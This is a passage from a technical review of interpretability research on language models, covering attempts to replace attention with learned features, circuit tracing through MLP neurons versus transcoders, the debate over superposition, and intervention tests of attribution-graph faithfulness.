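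Feature pairs can explain attention that makes no sense from the words alone. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had written a Zambian feature onto "a", and the strongest pair matched that feature with an Ivory Coast one. The later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", that head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

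### Replacing attention with learned features

The analyses above explain the model's own attention heads. Several groups have instead tried to replace attention with learned features, as transcoders replace MLP neurons. None has produced a replacement that is both faithful and easy to interpret, and Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they did not know how to build one.

The simplest option is to train a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer's outputs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) did this for models of up to 2 billion parameters and found readable features, including some for induction. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs and found them only moderately useful, because many resembled features already there. The features also don't show why a head attends to one token over another.

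Jermyn and colleagues also built multitoken transcoders, in which each feature moves between tokens using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Many of the 100,000 features they trained on an 18-layer model were interpretable. Restricting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error. This suggests that the model spreads some attention behaviours over several heads, so a single head is not always the right unit to label. But the transcoders reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

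To explain attention patterns, Jermyn and colleagues tried learning query and key features in matched pairs, where each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature. A thousand features on each side would then give a thousand pairs instead of a million. Around a thousand induction features made nearly all of the contribution, and the rest added almost nothing, however many there were. The simplest version of the method could not reproduce the original patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. An earlier attempt, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a mask to keep only a few of the possible pairs.

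*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's query-key space into a few parts without using a large dictionary. It then measures how much each part contributes to the attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. The method starts from an artificial task in which one head has to retrieve an item from the context.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) has gone furthest towards a full replacement. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike multitoken transcoders, these heads compute their own attention patterns. A 2025 version of the paper combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model. This produced a clear graph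 of induction but little else, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited abilities.

The public graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include attention use the same approach. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how Lorsa features appear as nodes alongside the transcoder features. Each Lorsa feature has a list of the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. Outside researchers can therefore study why information moved, at least in one small model. But Lorsa learns its own QK calculation, so it could attend to the same token as the original model for a different reason.

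Luger and colleagues see a further problem with Lorsa, multitoken transcoders and autoencoders trained on attention outputs. In all three, each feature can write only one direction to the residual stream. A head that copies any name it finds has to write many different directions, so these methods split a single behaviour into many features.

The remaining approach changes the language model itself. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) continues training a finished model with a penalty on attention connections, while requiring it to predict text as well as before. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, about 0.4% of the connections were enough to match the original loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges, and attention was much easier to trace in graphs built with cross-layer transcoders. But these graphs describe the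 retrained model and may not explain the original, because two models can predict text equally well and still compute their answers differently.

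## Tracing through the model's own neurons

The graphs described above all depend on a second network, but a researcher can use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead. This requires no additional training and introduces no reconstruction error, so the graph needs no error nodes. The same method also works at every stage of a model's training, whereas a transcoder fits one fixed set of weights.

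If most neurons are polysemantic, a neuron graph can be accurate and still make no sense to anyone. Early surveys found few interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric Anthropic used in 2023, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

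### Keeping only the most active neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with a simple neuron baseline. They set every neuron with an activation below a chosen cut-off to zero and left the rest unchanged. Raising the cut-off leaves fewer, more readable neurons but discards more of each MLP layer's output. The baseline did not match either kind of transcoder at any cut-off they tried. To compare whole graphs, they used a cut-off at which the remaining neurons were about as readable as the features of their smallest transcoders.

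The baseline ranks neurons by how active they are, which is a poor guide to their effect on the output. A cut-off can therefore keep neurons that have no effect and drop ones that directly affect the answer. In gated models, activations can also be strongly negative, and a rule that removes everything below a positive threshold would remove those neurons too. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its models to show whether this affected the result.

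### Which numbers count as neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons. They object that Ameisen and colleagues left out the simplest comparison, the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of features. They also think most work on sparse autoencoder circuits used the wrong numbers as "neurons" and ranked them with a noisy method.

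That work took its baseline from the MLP layer's output, the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. The neurons themselves are the 14,336 activations one step earlier. Only these each have their own nonlinearity, which encourages a model to align concepts with neurons. Each neuron adds a vector that spreads over all 4,096 output coordinates, so each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons.

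Arora and colleagues tested both choices on subject-verb agreement, using a standard set of sentence templates:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Verb if the subject changed number |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each template they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the most important units, and 40 other pairs to test them. The measure $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average value and calculated

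$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ means that every unit is at its average. If the full model gives a difference of 5, the averaged model gives 1 and the circuit gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else alone. They call the resulting score completeness, but it has nothing to do with the completeness score of an attribution graph. Here the best value is 0, because a circuit that contains everything relevant should leave nothing behind.

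Using real activations instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller with similar scores. Circuits of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but this gap depended on the ranking method.

### Ranking neurons with one backward pass

The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's value in steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original. At each step it measures how fast the output changes with that neuron, and then it averages these rates. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which requires ten backward passes. The estimate is also noisy in deep models.

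They replaced it with a method called RelP, which needs a single backward pass. The forward pass stays exactly as it was. On the way back, the software treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, as in a transcoder graph, and does something similar inside each neuron. A neuron's score is then

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

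where $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is the altered one, and the derivative comes from the modified backward pass.

Neurons need this extra treatment because a transcoder edge stops at the *input* to a feature, where everything is still a plain sum. A neuron graph has to go on to the activation itself, and in Llama that activation is a product:

$$n = g\,\sigma(g)\,u .$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two readings of the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 2 and $u$ is 3, $\sigma(g)$ is about 0.88 and the activation is about 5.3. RelP treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant 0.88. Multiplying each reading by its derivative then credits 5.3 each to $g$ and $u$, which adds up to twice the activation, so RelP halves both credits. Without this "half rule", credit would double each time a path went through an MLP layer, and a path through ten layers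 would get 1,024 times the correct credit.

The rule makes the credits add up correctly, but they still depend on an approximation that holds only near the recorded values. If $g$ fell from 2 to 1, the frozen formula would give an activation of about 2.6, while the real neuron's would drop to about 2.2. Both kinds of graph therefore approximate the MLP layer. A transcoder graph replaces the layer with learned features, while a neuron graph keeps the real neurons but replaces their response with one that fits a single prompt.

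For edges between neurons, the software can also block the backward pass at every MLP layer in between. Each edge then measures only the source neuron's direct effect on the target, as in a transcoder graph. Arora and colleagues scale each edge by its target's score for the output. If a source supplies a quarter of a neuron's activation and that neuron has a score of 0.8, the edge gets a weight of 0.2.

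### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. The study counts a neuron at each token position separately, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million candidates, and the circuit uses fewer than one in 10,000 of them. RelP also slightly improved the results for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, but it helped neurons more, which closed the gap between the two. Results were broadly similar for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where neurons were competitive with autoencoders. For the 2B model, using a larger autoencoder made little difference.

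The autoencoders had one advantage in this comparison, because their circuits could include reconstruction error as a node. An error node holds a whole vector of unexplained activity, while a neuron holds only one number. A fair count would give the autoencoders no credit for error nodes, since nobody can interpret them.

The sentence pairs made the task easier for every method. The two sentences in a pair differ only in number, so the ranking picks out units that respond to number and ignores those that handle the rest of the task. To see how much this mattered, Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking with the original sentences alone. Circuits made of neurons were again much smaller than those made of the other representations. The overall pattern also held when they set the excluded units to zero instead of to their averages.

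The results for edges are less encouraging. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That was better than the alternatives they tried, but a graph with that many edges is too large for a person to read.

RelP is not clearly the best method everywhere. On a public benchmark for finding circuits among larger components, such as attention heads and whole MLP layers, RelP and an older method that also relies on gradients both had an average error of 0.08.

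### Why the result changed

Ameisen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues reached different conclusions partly because they tested neurons on different tasks. In the thresholded baseline, the surviving neurons had to replace the complete MLP outputs on ordinary text, so a neuron that mattered for any purpose counted, and removing many weakly active ones could add up to a large error. In the agreement test, a circuit only had to recover the choice between two verb forms, such as "is" and "are", and two hundred neurons can be enough for that even if they are too few to write the rest of the sentence.

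The two studies also compared neurons with different methods. Arora and colleagues compared them with sparse autoencoders, so their benchmark doesn't show that neurons match cross-layer transcoders. The work by Shabalin and Piotrowski is a closer test of that, because it compared corrected neurons with transcoders. Arora and colleagues also didn't score path length, on which cross-layer transcoders have a built-in advantage.

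Arora and colleagues showed, more narrowly, that neurons did poorly in earlier work partly because of how researchers had chosen and ranked them. This is still important because those earlier results can't then count as strong evidence that neurons are unusable.

### The Dallas prompt in neurons

Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After removing 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logit of the top five tokens. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful labels, which a language model had written for an earlier project, and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

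The researchers then strengthened or suppressed each group of neurons. This changed the model's top prediction for every one of the six groups except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

A different model and a different kind of unit produced strikingly similar results, with the same six groups, but the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, and the 23 neurons are only 9% of the graph. Some of these neurons also have imperfect labels. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

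A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two directions, or poles, often need separate labels. For example, one neuron in the agreement circuits mattered for "The secretaries near the cars". The automatic label for its positive side mentions the Portuguese word "podem". On its negative side, the neuron responds to plural subjects in English, but the model-written label for that side mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". A reader could not tell from that label that the neuron tracks grammatical number.

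The first limitation Arora and colleagues list is that any reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group and describe the neurons.

### Testing what a neuron's label predicts

The interpretability company Goodfire has since tested neurons one at a time in a much newer model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small MLP blocks.

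They first removed weak activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The method resembles the thresholded baseline and seems to work better, although the model, the rule and the measure of success all differ. The loss is also an average, so predictions on particular prompts could be much worse. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 7.8% would leave about 36,000 neurons per token, compared with at most a few hundred active features for the transcoders described earlier. Attribution is still needed to narrow these down to a readable graph.

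Next, Tigges and colleagues looked at what each neuron does when strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, whereas earlier surveys mostly compared the texts that activate a neuron. They then grouped cases with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

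AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Three tests measured how useful the descriptions were:

- **Detection.** A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where it was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the removed activations undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
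- **Synthesis.** Using the description, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the hardest of these to pass with a vague label, because it requires both the timing and the strength of each activation, and errors show up in the model's own predictions. Detection is easier because a random passage is usually about something else. A description like "American places" could do well for the Colorado neuron, but it would do much worse if the alternatives were passages about Utah and Nebraska.

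Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results are strongest where the activations are strongest, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The tests concern single neurons, and a graph with hundreds of well-described neurons could still be hard to follow.

### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata, one of the researchers on the Goodfire study, goes further in an October 2026 essay and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of what researchers had seen. He calls the essay "an informal research essay and working hypothesis", and its figures for language models come from preliminary audits.

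Cammarata argues that the concepts sharing a neuron are usually related, but in ways that people miss. Many would be unrelated if superposition caused the sharing. In what he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron begins by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each a small step from the last. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the two patterns were unrelated.

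He reinterprets a famous example in the same way. InceptionV1, an early image model, has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he explains that both contain a pointed, V-shaped outline, and that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah had found another example, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Superposition would require a later neuron to read that combination back out. Cammarata now says that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape.

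He also retrained versions of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones. Superposition predicts more arbitrary mixing in smaller models, so this is the essay's most direct evidence against it. But these are image models, and a language model has to represent far more concepts.

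The main figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B, where Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single function. They do not establish a rise from the 1.7% of 2023, because the models, tools and criteria have all changed, a point the blogger thezvi also makes in *I Can See Everything*.

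In a second audit, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Because the model was the same, better tools or looser criteria must explain the whole difference in results. To separate the two effects, raters who don't know the hoped-for result would need to apply both sets of criteria to the same neurons.

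Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criteria are too loose. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he still finds several of its examples polysemantic. Better labels alone wouldn't remove his other worry, reported by Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, and that a neuron might mean something different in combination with others.

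That second objection matters most for tracing, because the audits mainly test whether a neuron represents several concepts, so they could miss a concept that is spread over several neurons. Even if every neuron represented one clear concept, the model might represent Vermont through weak activity across dozens of neurons for New England, maple syrup and small towns, with no neuron that a reader could label "Vermont".

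### Neurons and transcoders on the same prompts

Something like this may have happened in the one direct comparison of the two kinds of graph. Patel and colleagues ran their automatic annotation on neuron graphs and transcoder graphs of Gemma 2 2B for the same 100 questions about capitals. They tried to treat both kinds of unit equally, collecting example texts for the neurons from the same corpus Gemma Scope had used, with matching limits on length and quantity, and describing each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. GPT-5 mini then grouped both kinds of unit using the same instructions.

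| | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units per graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Units placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a Vermont group but the neuron graph didn't. For Wilmington, in Delaware, the neuron graph was missing groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept.

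The percentages alone overstate the difference. Patel and colleagues kept about 150 neurons per graph so that the number placed in groups would be similar, and going further down the ranking brings in less important units, which are harder to place. They had also developed the instructions on transcoder features. A reader has to go through about three times as many neurons to find roughly the same number of usable ones, which is a more useful comparison. The Vermont group might be missing because the neurons carry the information in a form that no label captures, or because the labels are poor. Patel and colleagues did not report how often the intermediate step was missing across all 100 neuron graphs, and two examples are too few to show whether it is usually missing or present.

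Supporters of neurons and transcoders disagree mainly about which gaps in the explanation to accept. A transcoder graph leaves unexplained whatever falls into its error nodes. Unlabelled neurons leave much the same kind of gap in a neuron graph. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether one counts only the errors, which favours neurons, or only the readable units, which favours transcoders.

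A better test would measure both losses together. A researcher would build a neuron graph, a per-layer transcoder graph and a cross-layer transcoder graph for the same model and prompts. In each graph, they would keep only the units whose labels predict their activations on new text, including closely related text. They would set everything else, including transcoder errors, to its average in the original model, and then measure how much of the original logit difference remained for graphs of 25, 50, 100 and 200 units.

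If 50 well-labelled neurons preserved as much of the answer as 50 well-labelled features, there would be little reason to train a transcoder for that task. If it took 150 neurons, the choice would depend on whether skipping the training was worth reading 100 more labels. If even 200 labelled neurons left most of the answer unexplained, the missing information would have to be in neurons that people can't yet describe, as one would expect from superposition. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness at different circuit sizes but didn't require good labels, and Patel and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness when they compared labels. The 100 questions about capitals would be convenient for combining the two measurements, since both kinds of graph already exist for them.

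## Testing a graph by changing activations

The error nodes make the local replacement model match the original on the recorded prompt, whether or not the two use the same steps. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change activations in the original model and check whether later activations and the output change as the graph implies.

A tangent line has the same weakness. The curve $x^2$ and its tangent $2x - 1$ both equal 1 at $x = 1$, so their values there can't distinguish them. They are still close at $x = 1.1$ (1.21 and 1.20), but far apart at $x = 3$ (9 and 5). Changing an activation is like moving away from $x = 1$, which can reveal such a difference.

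### The same output by another mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example of a transcoder that matches a model's outputs and still misdescribes it. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to place low confidence in it. The original model is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) .$$

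Each output depends only on its own input. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer, and in 5% of the training data the input was the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this whole point and writes it out again:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b) .$$

The sparsity penalty favors this because it is smaller for one active feature than for three. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On $p$, the feature writes 1, 1, 1 to the first three outputs, as the original does. If the first input drops to 0.5, the original gives 0.5, 1, 1, but the feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. A graph traced on $p$ would show all three inputs driving each output, although each output depends on only one of them in the original.

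Olah tried to fix this by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which is the rate at which each output changes with each input. This removed the memorised feature, but some of the other features were still slightly wrong. Olah doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly in a real model, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that the transcoder shouldn't copy.

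### Constrained patching

Nobody knows the right mechanism of a real language model in advance, so researchers have to intervene. With a cross-layer transcoder this is awkward, because one feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature $s$ and a new activation $a_s'$ to replace the recorded $a_s$. Zero switches the feature off.
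3. Choose a range of layers in which to apply the change.
4. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, adjust the saved MLP output $y^{\ell}$ by the change in what the feature writes there:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a_s' - a_s)\, W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell} .$$

5. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values, run the rest of the original model, and record the later features and the logits.

In the earlier example, a feature in layer 10 acts on a feature in layer 13 with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 through layers 10, 11 and 12, which sum to 0.8. If the researcher changes the first feature's activation from 2 to −2 across all three layers, the second feature's input changes by −4 × 0.8, or −3.2.

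A simpler method would be to add the change to the residual stream at every layer while the model runs, but this can count the same effect twice. Suppose layer 11 writes a signal for Copenhagen only because it read that signal from layer 10. Removing the signal at layer 10 already stops layer 11 from writing it. A researcher who also subtracts layer 11's share removes that share twice, and the signal turns negative. Over many layers, the excess could become large. Constrained patching subtracts the share once, from the saved output, and layer 11 can't respond further because its output is fixed.

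The disadvantage is that no other MLP layer in the range can respond either. A patch over layers 1 to 5 changes a feature in layer 3, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 block much of that change's effect on later layers. If the range runs to the last layer, every later MLP output is fixed and the experiment tests nothing. A short range lets more of the model respond but omits whatever the feature itself writes to later layers, so no range captures the feature's entire effect.

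Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the change. The researcher recomputes the features layer by layer, letting each take a new value, and puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model at the end of the range. This also avoids double counting, because the features replace the MLP layers within the range, so those layers can't add their own response. But errors accumulate each time the transcoder encodes and decodes the stream, and the responses inside the range come from the replacement model, whose accuracy is being tested. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider constrained patching better suited to checking particular edges.

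### Which results count as evidence

As in the acronym tests, direct effects are weak evidence. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting feature C, and C raising the logit for some token. If a researcher suppresses A over a range of layers that ends where B reads the residual stream, B is certain to respond, even if the original model doesn't use B at all.

Measuring C is a real test of the graph because the expected drop might not occur. C will fall as expected only if the original MLP layers, with their own neurons, turn the altered residual stream into the outputs that the transcoder attributes to B. The same applies to the token's logit.

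A successful test shows that pushing the original model in A's direction has the expected consequences. It doesn't show that the original model treats A as a single unit, because the manipulated features belong to the transcoder, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

A large enough change to the activations in almost any direction might disrupt the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a control: a random set of features from outside all the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer as the group being tested. If suppressing the random set disrupts the output as much as suppressing the "Texas" group, the experiment gives little evidence that the output depends on the "Texas" group in particular.

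Researchers often have to change activations by large amounts to see an effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often did not change the model's prediction meaningfully, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. When they added a feature that had been inactive, they often used values well above its typical range. They suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely, likely because a patch leaves out what the feature writes after the patched layers and because several features often share a role.

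A transcoder feature is never negative in an ordinary run, so these negative values put the model into a state it would not normally reach. If suppressing a feature at five times its recorded strength changes the answer, the feature's direction can influence the answer. But such an experiment can't measure how much the feature contributed at its normal strength.

The tests have another gap because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their recorded values, as they do in the graph. A feature that only helps a head attend to the right token would look useless in both the graph and the tests. The tests also don't show whether a confirmed effect would survive if attention patterns could change, as they can in normal use. The experiments on "Aunt Sally", which altered the QK calculation itself, address part of this gap.

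### Systematic checks on 18L

Researchers choose which individual experiments to run and which to publish, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader checks using their 18-layer research model.

In the first experiment, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph was the best predictor of the size of this change, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. Tracing indirect paths therefore adds information that a list of strong activations lacks.

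In the second check, Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features, switched off the earlier one by patching its own layer and the next two, and recorded the relative change in the later one. The Spearman correlation between this change and the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if ranking the pairs by influence and by effect gave the same order, and about 0 if the rankings were unrelated. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

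That is a good result, but the figure probably overstates the graphs' accuracy. Many of the pairs presumably include direct effects inside the patched layers, which are almost guaranteed. Both quantities are also unsigned, so a graph could swap excitation and inhibition and still score well.

The third check applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the resulting changes. The perturbations included random directions as well as changes to earlier features. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Even with its size adjusted perfectly, a prediction at that angle has an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so nearly all the error at this distance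 seems to come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction gets worse gradually, while the size can become badly wrong. Larger transcoders did worse on size and slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators are the cause. In the original model, a perturbation that makes the residual stream vector longer also increases the number it is divided by, which damps the effect. The local replacement model lacks this damping because it keeps dividing by the old number.

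Per-layer transcoders had cosine scores similar to those of cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but the error of the largest per-layer transcoders then grew slightly faster than that of the cross-layer ones.

These results seem at odds with the many individual experiments that came out as expected, but those experiments used an easier standard. They usually suppressed a whole group of features, used the range of layers with the largest effect, and checked whether later groups changed in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their circuits may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". Claims about effects on the next few layers deserve more trust than claims about a long chain of effects.

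Simplifying a circuit for readers can also make it less faithful to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in earlier work on autoencoder circuits by Marks and others, the circuits the researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean recovering the full model's behaviour.

### Later measurements

Draye and colleagues later reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Both scores come from the local replacement model and don't test the original model, so they don't measure the same thing as the earlier figures, even though they look better.

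Bringing the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's doesn't necessarily improve these scores either. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues describe training GPT-2 transcoders further for this purpose. The extra training reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a closer counterpart of the pairwise check to an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. It traces the model with per-layer transcoders, then switches off single features in the original model and compares the effects on 86 target features with the influence shown in the graphs. The targets came from the case studies, so they are not an independent sample, but the researchers did not hand-pick the pairs within each graph. They describe the agreement as comparable to the 2025 result for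 language models, but note that the two tests are not identical.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

Some doubts about faithfulness apply to cross-layer transcoders in particular. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer graph collapsed a chain of Copenhagen features that did more than repeat each other. In the per-layer graph, these features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other from layer to layer.

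The cross-layer graph can't show this exchange because its layer-1 features write the Copenhagen signal directly into the later layers, leaving no later Copenhagen feature for Denmark to strengthen. If the original model has this exchange, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the Denmark signal contributes to the Copenhagen signal in the original model. One test would be to suppress the Denmark signal in a middle layer and see whether the Copenhagen signal weakens in later layers. The patch would have to end before those later layers, because fixing the outputs of all the layers involved would block the effect being tested.

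*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this is a systematic problem. The researchers built a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines the results with AND.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. According to a longer post on the same work, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Yet the original model can no longer compute the answer when the one neuron in its second layer is removed. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same model found the intermediate step.

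The sparsity penalty helps to explain the shortcut. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers only doubles that length compared with writing to one, whereas four separate features would each incur their own penalty. The total penalty is therefore lower when one feature computes a result early and writes it to all the later layers.

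The researchers found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B for several dozen prompts, nearly all the contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers when the graphs used a cross-layer transcoder, but the contribution built up steadily across layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

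The choice of transcoder can change the conclusion a researcher draws. Gemma completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the cross-layer graph, early features for individual tokens connected almost directly to the answer, which suggested pure memorisation. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for forms of "sell". Suppressing the verb-list features made Gemma write "selling" instead, and it had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

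That experiment is decent evidence that Gemma uses something like the verb features, which had no counterpart in the cross-layer graph. It doesn't establish the rest of the per-layer account. The researchers concede that per-layer transcoders might show intermediate steps that don't exist in the model. Their toy model is also tiny, and a lookup table that works for 16 inputs may be impossible for ordinary text. They suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, but had not tried it. A commenter who tried it on Qwen3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

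### A circuit that was already known

For one task, researchers could compare a graph with a mechanism that had already been worked out. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that together suppress two-digit years below the starting year and promote those above it. Dunefsky and colleagues revisited the circuit with per-layer transcoders in 2024.

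Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the exercise with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. The researchers traced the 1711 sentence and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. They then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and calculated which answers each feature directly promoted. These are five of the features they describe:

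| Starting years that activate it | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 06 to 14 | From just over 10 to about 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Small numbers, while suppressing large ones |
| Odd years | Even numbers |

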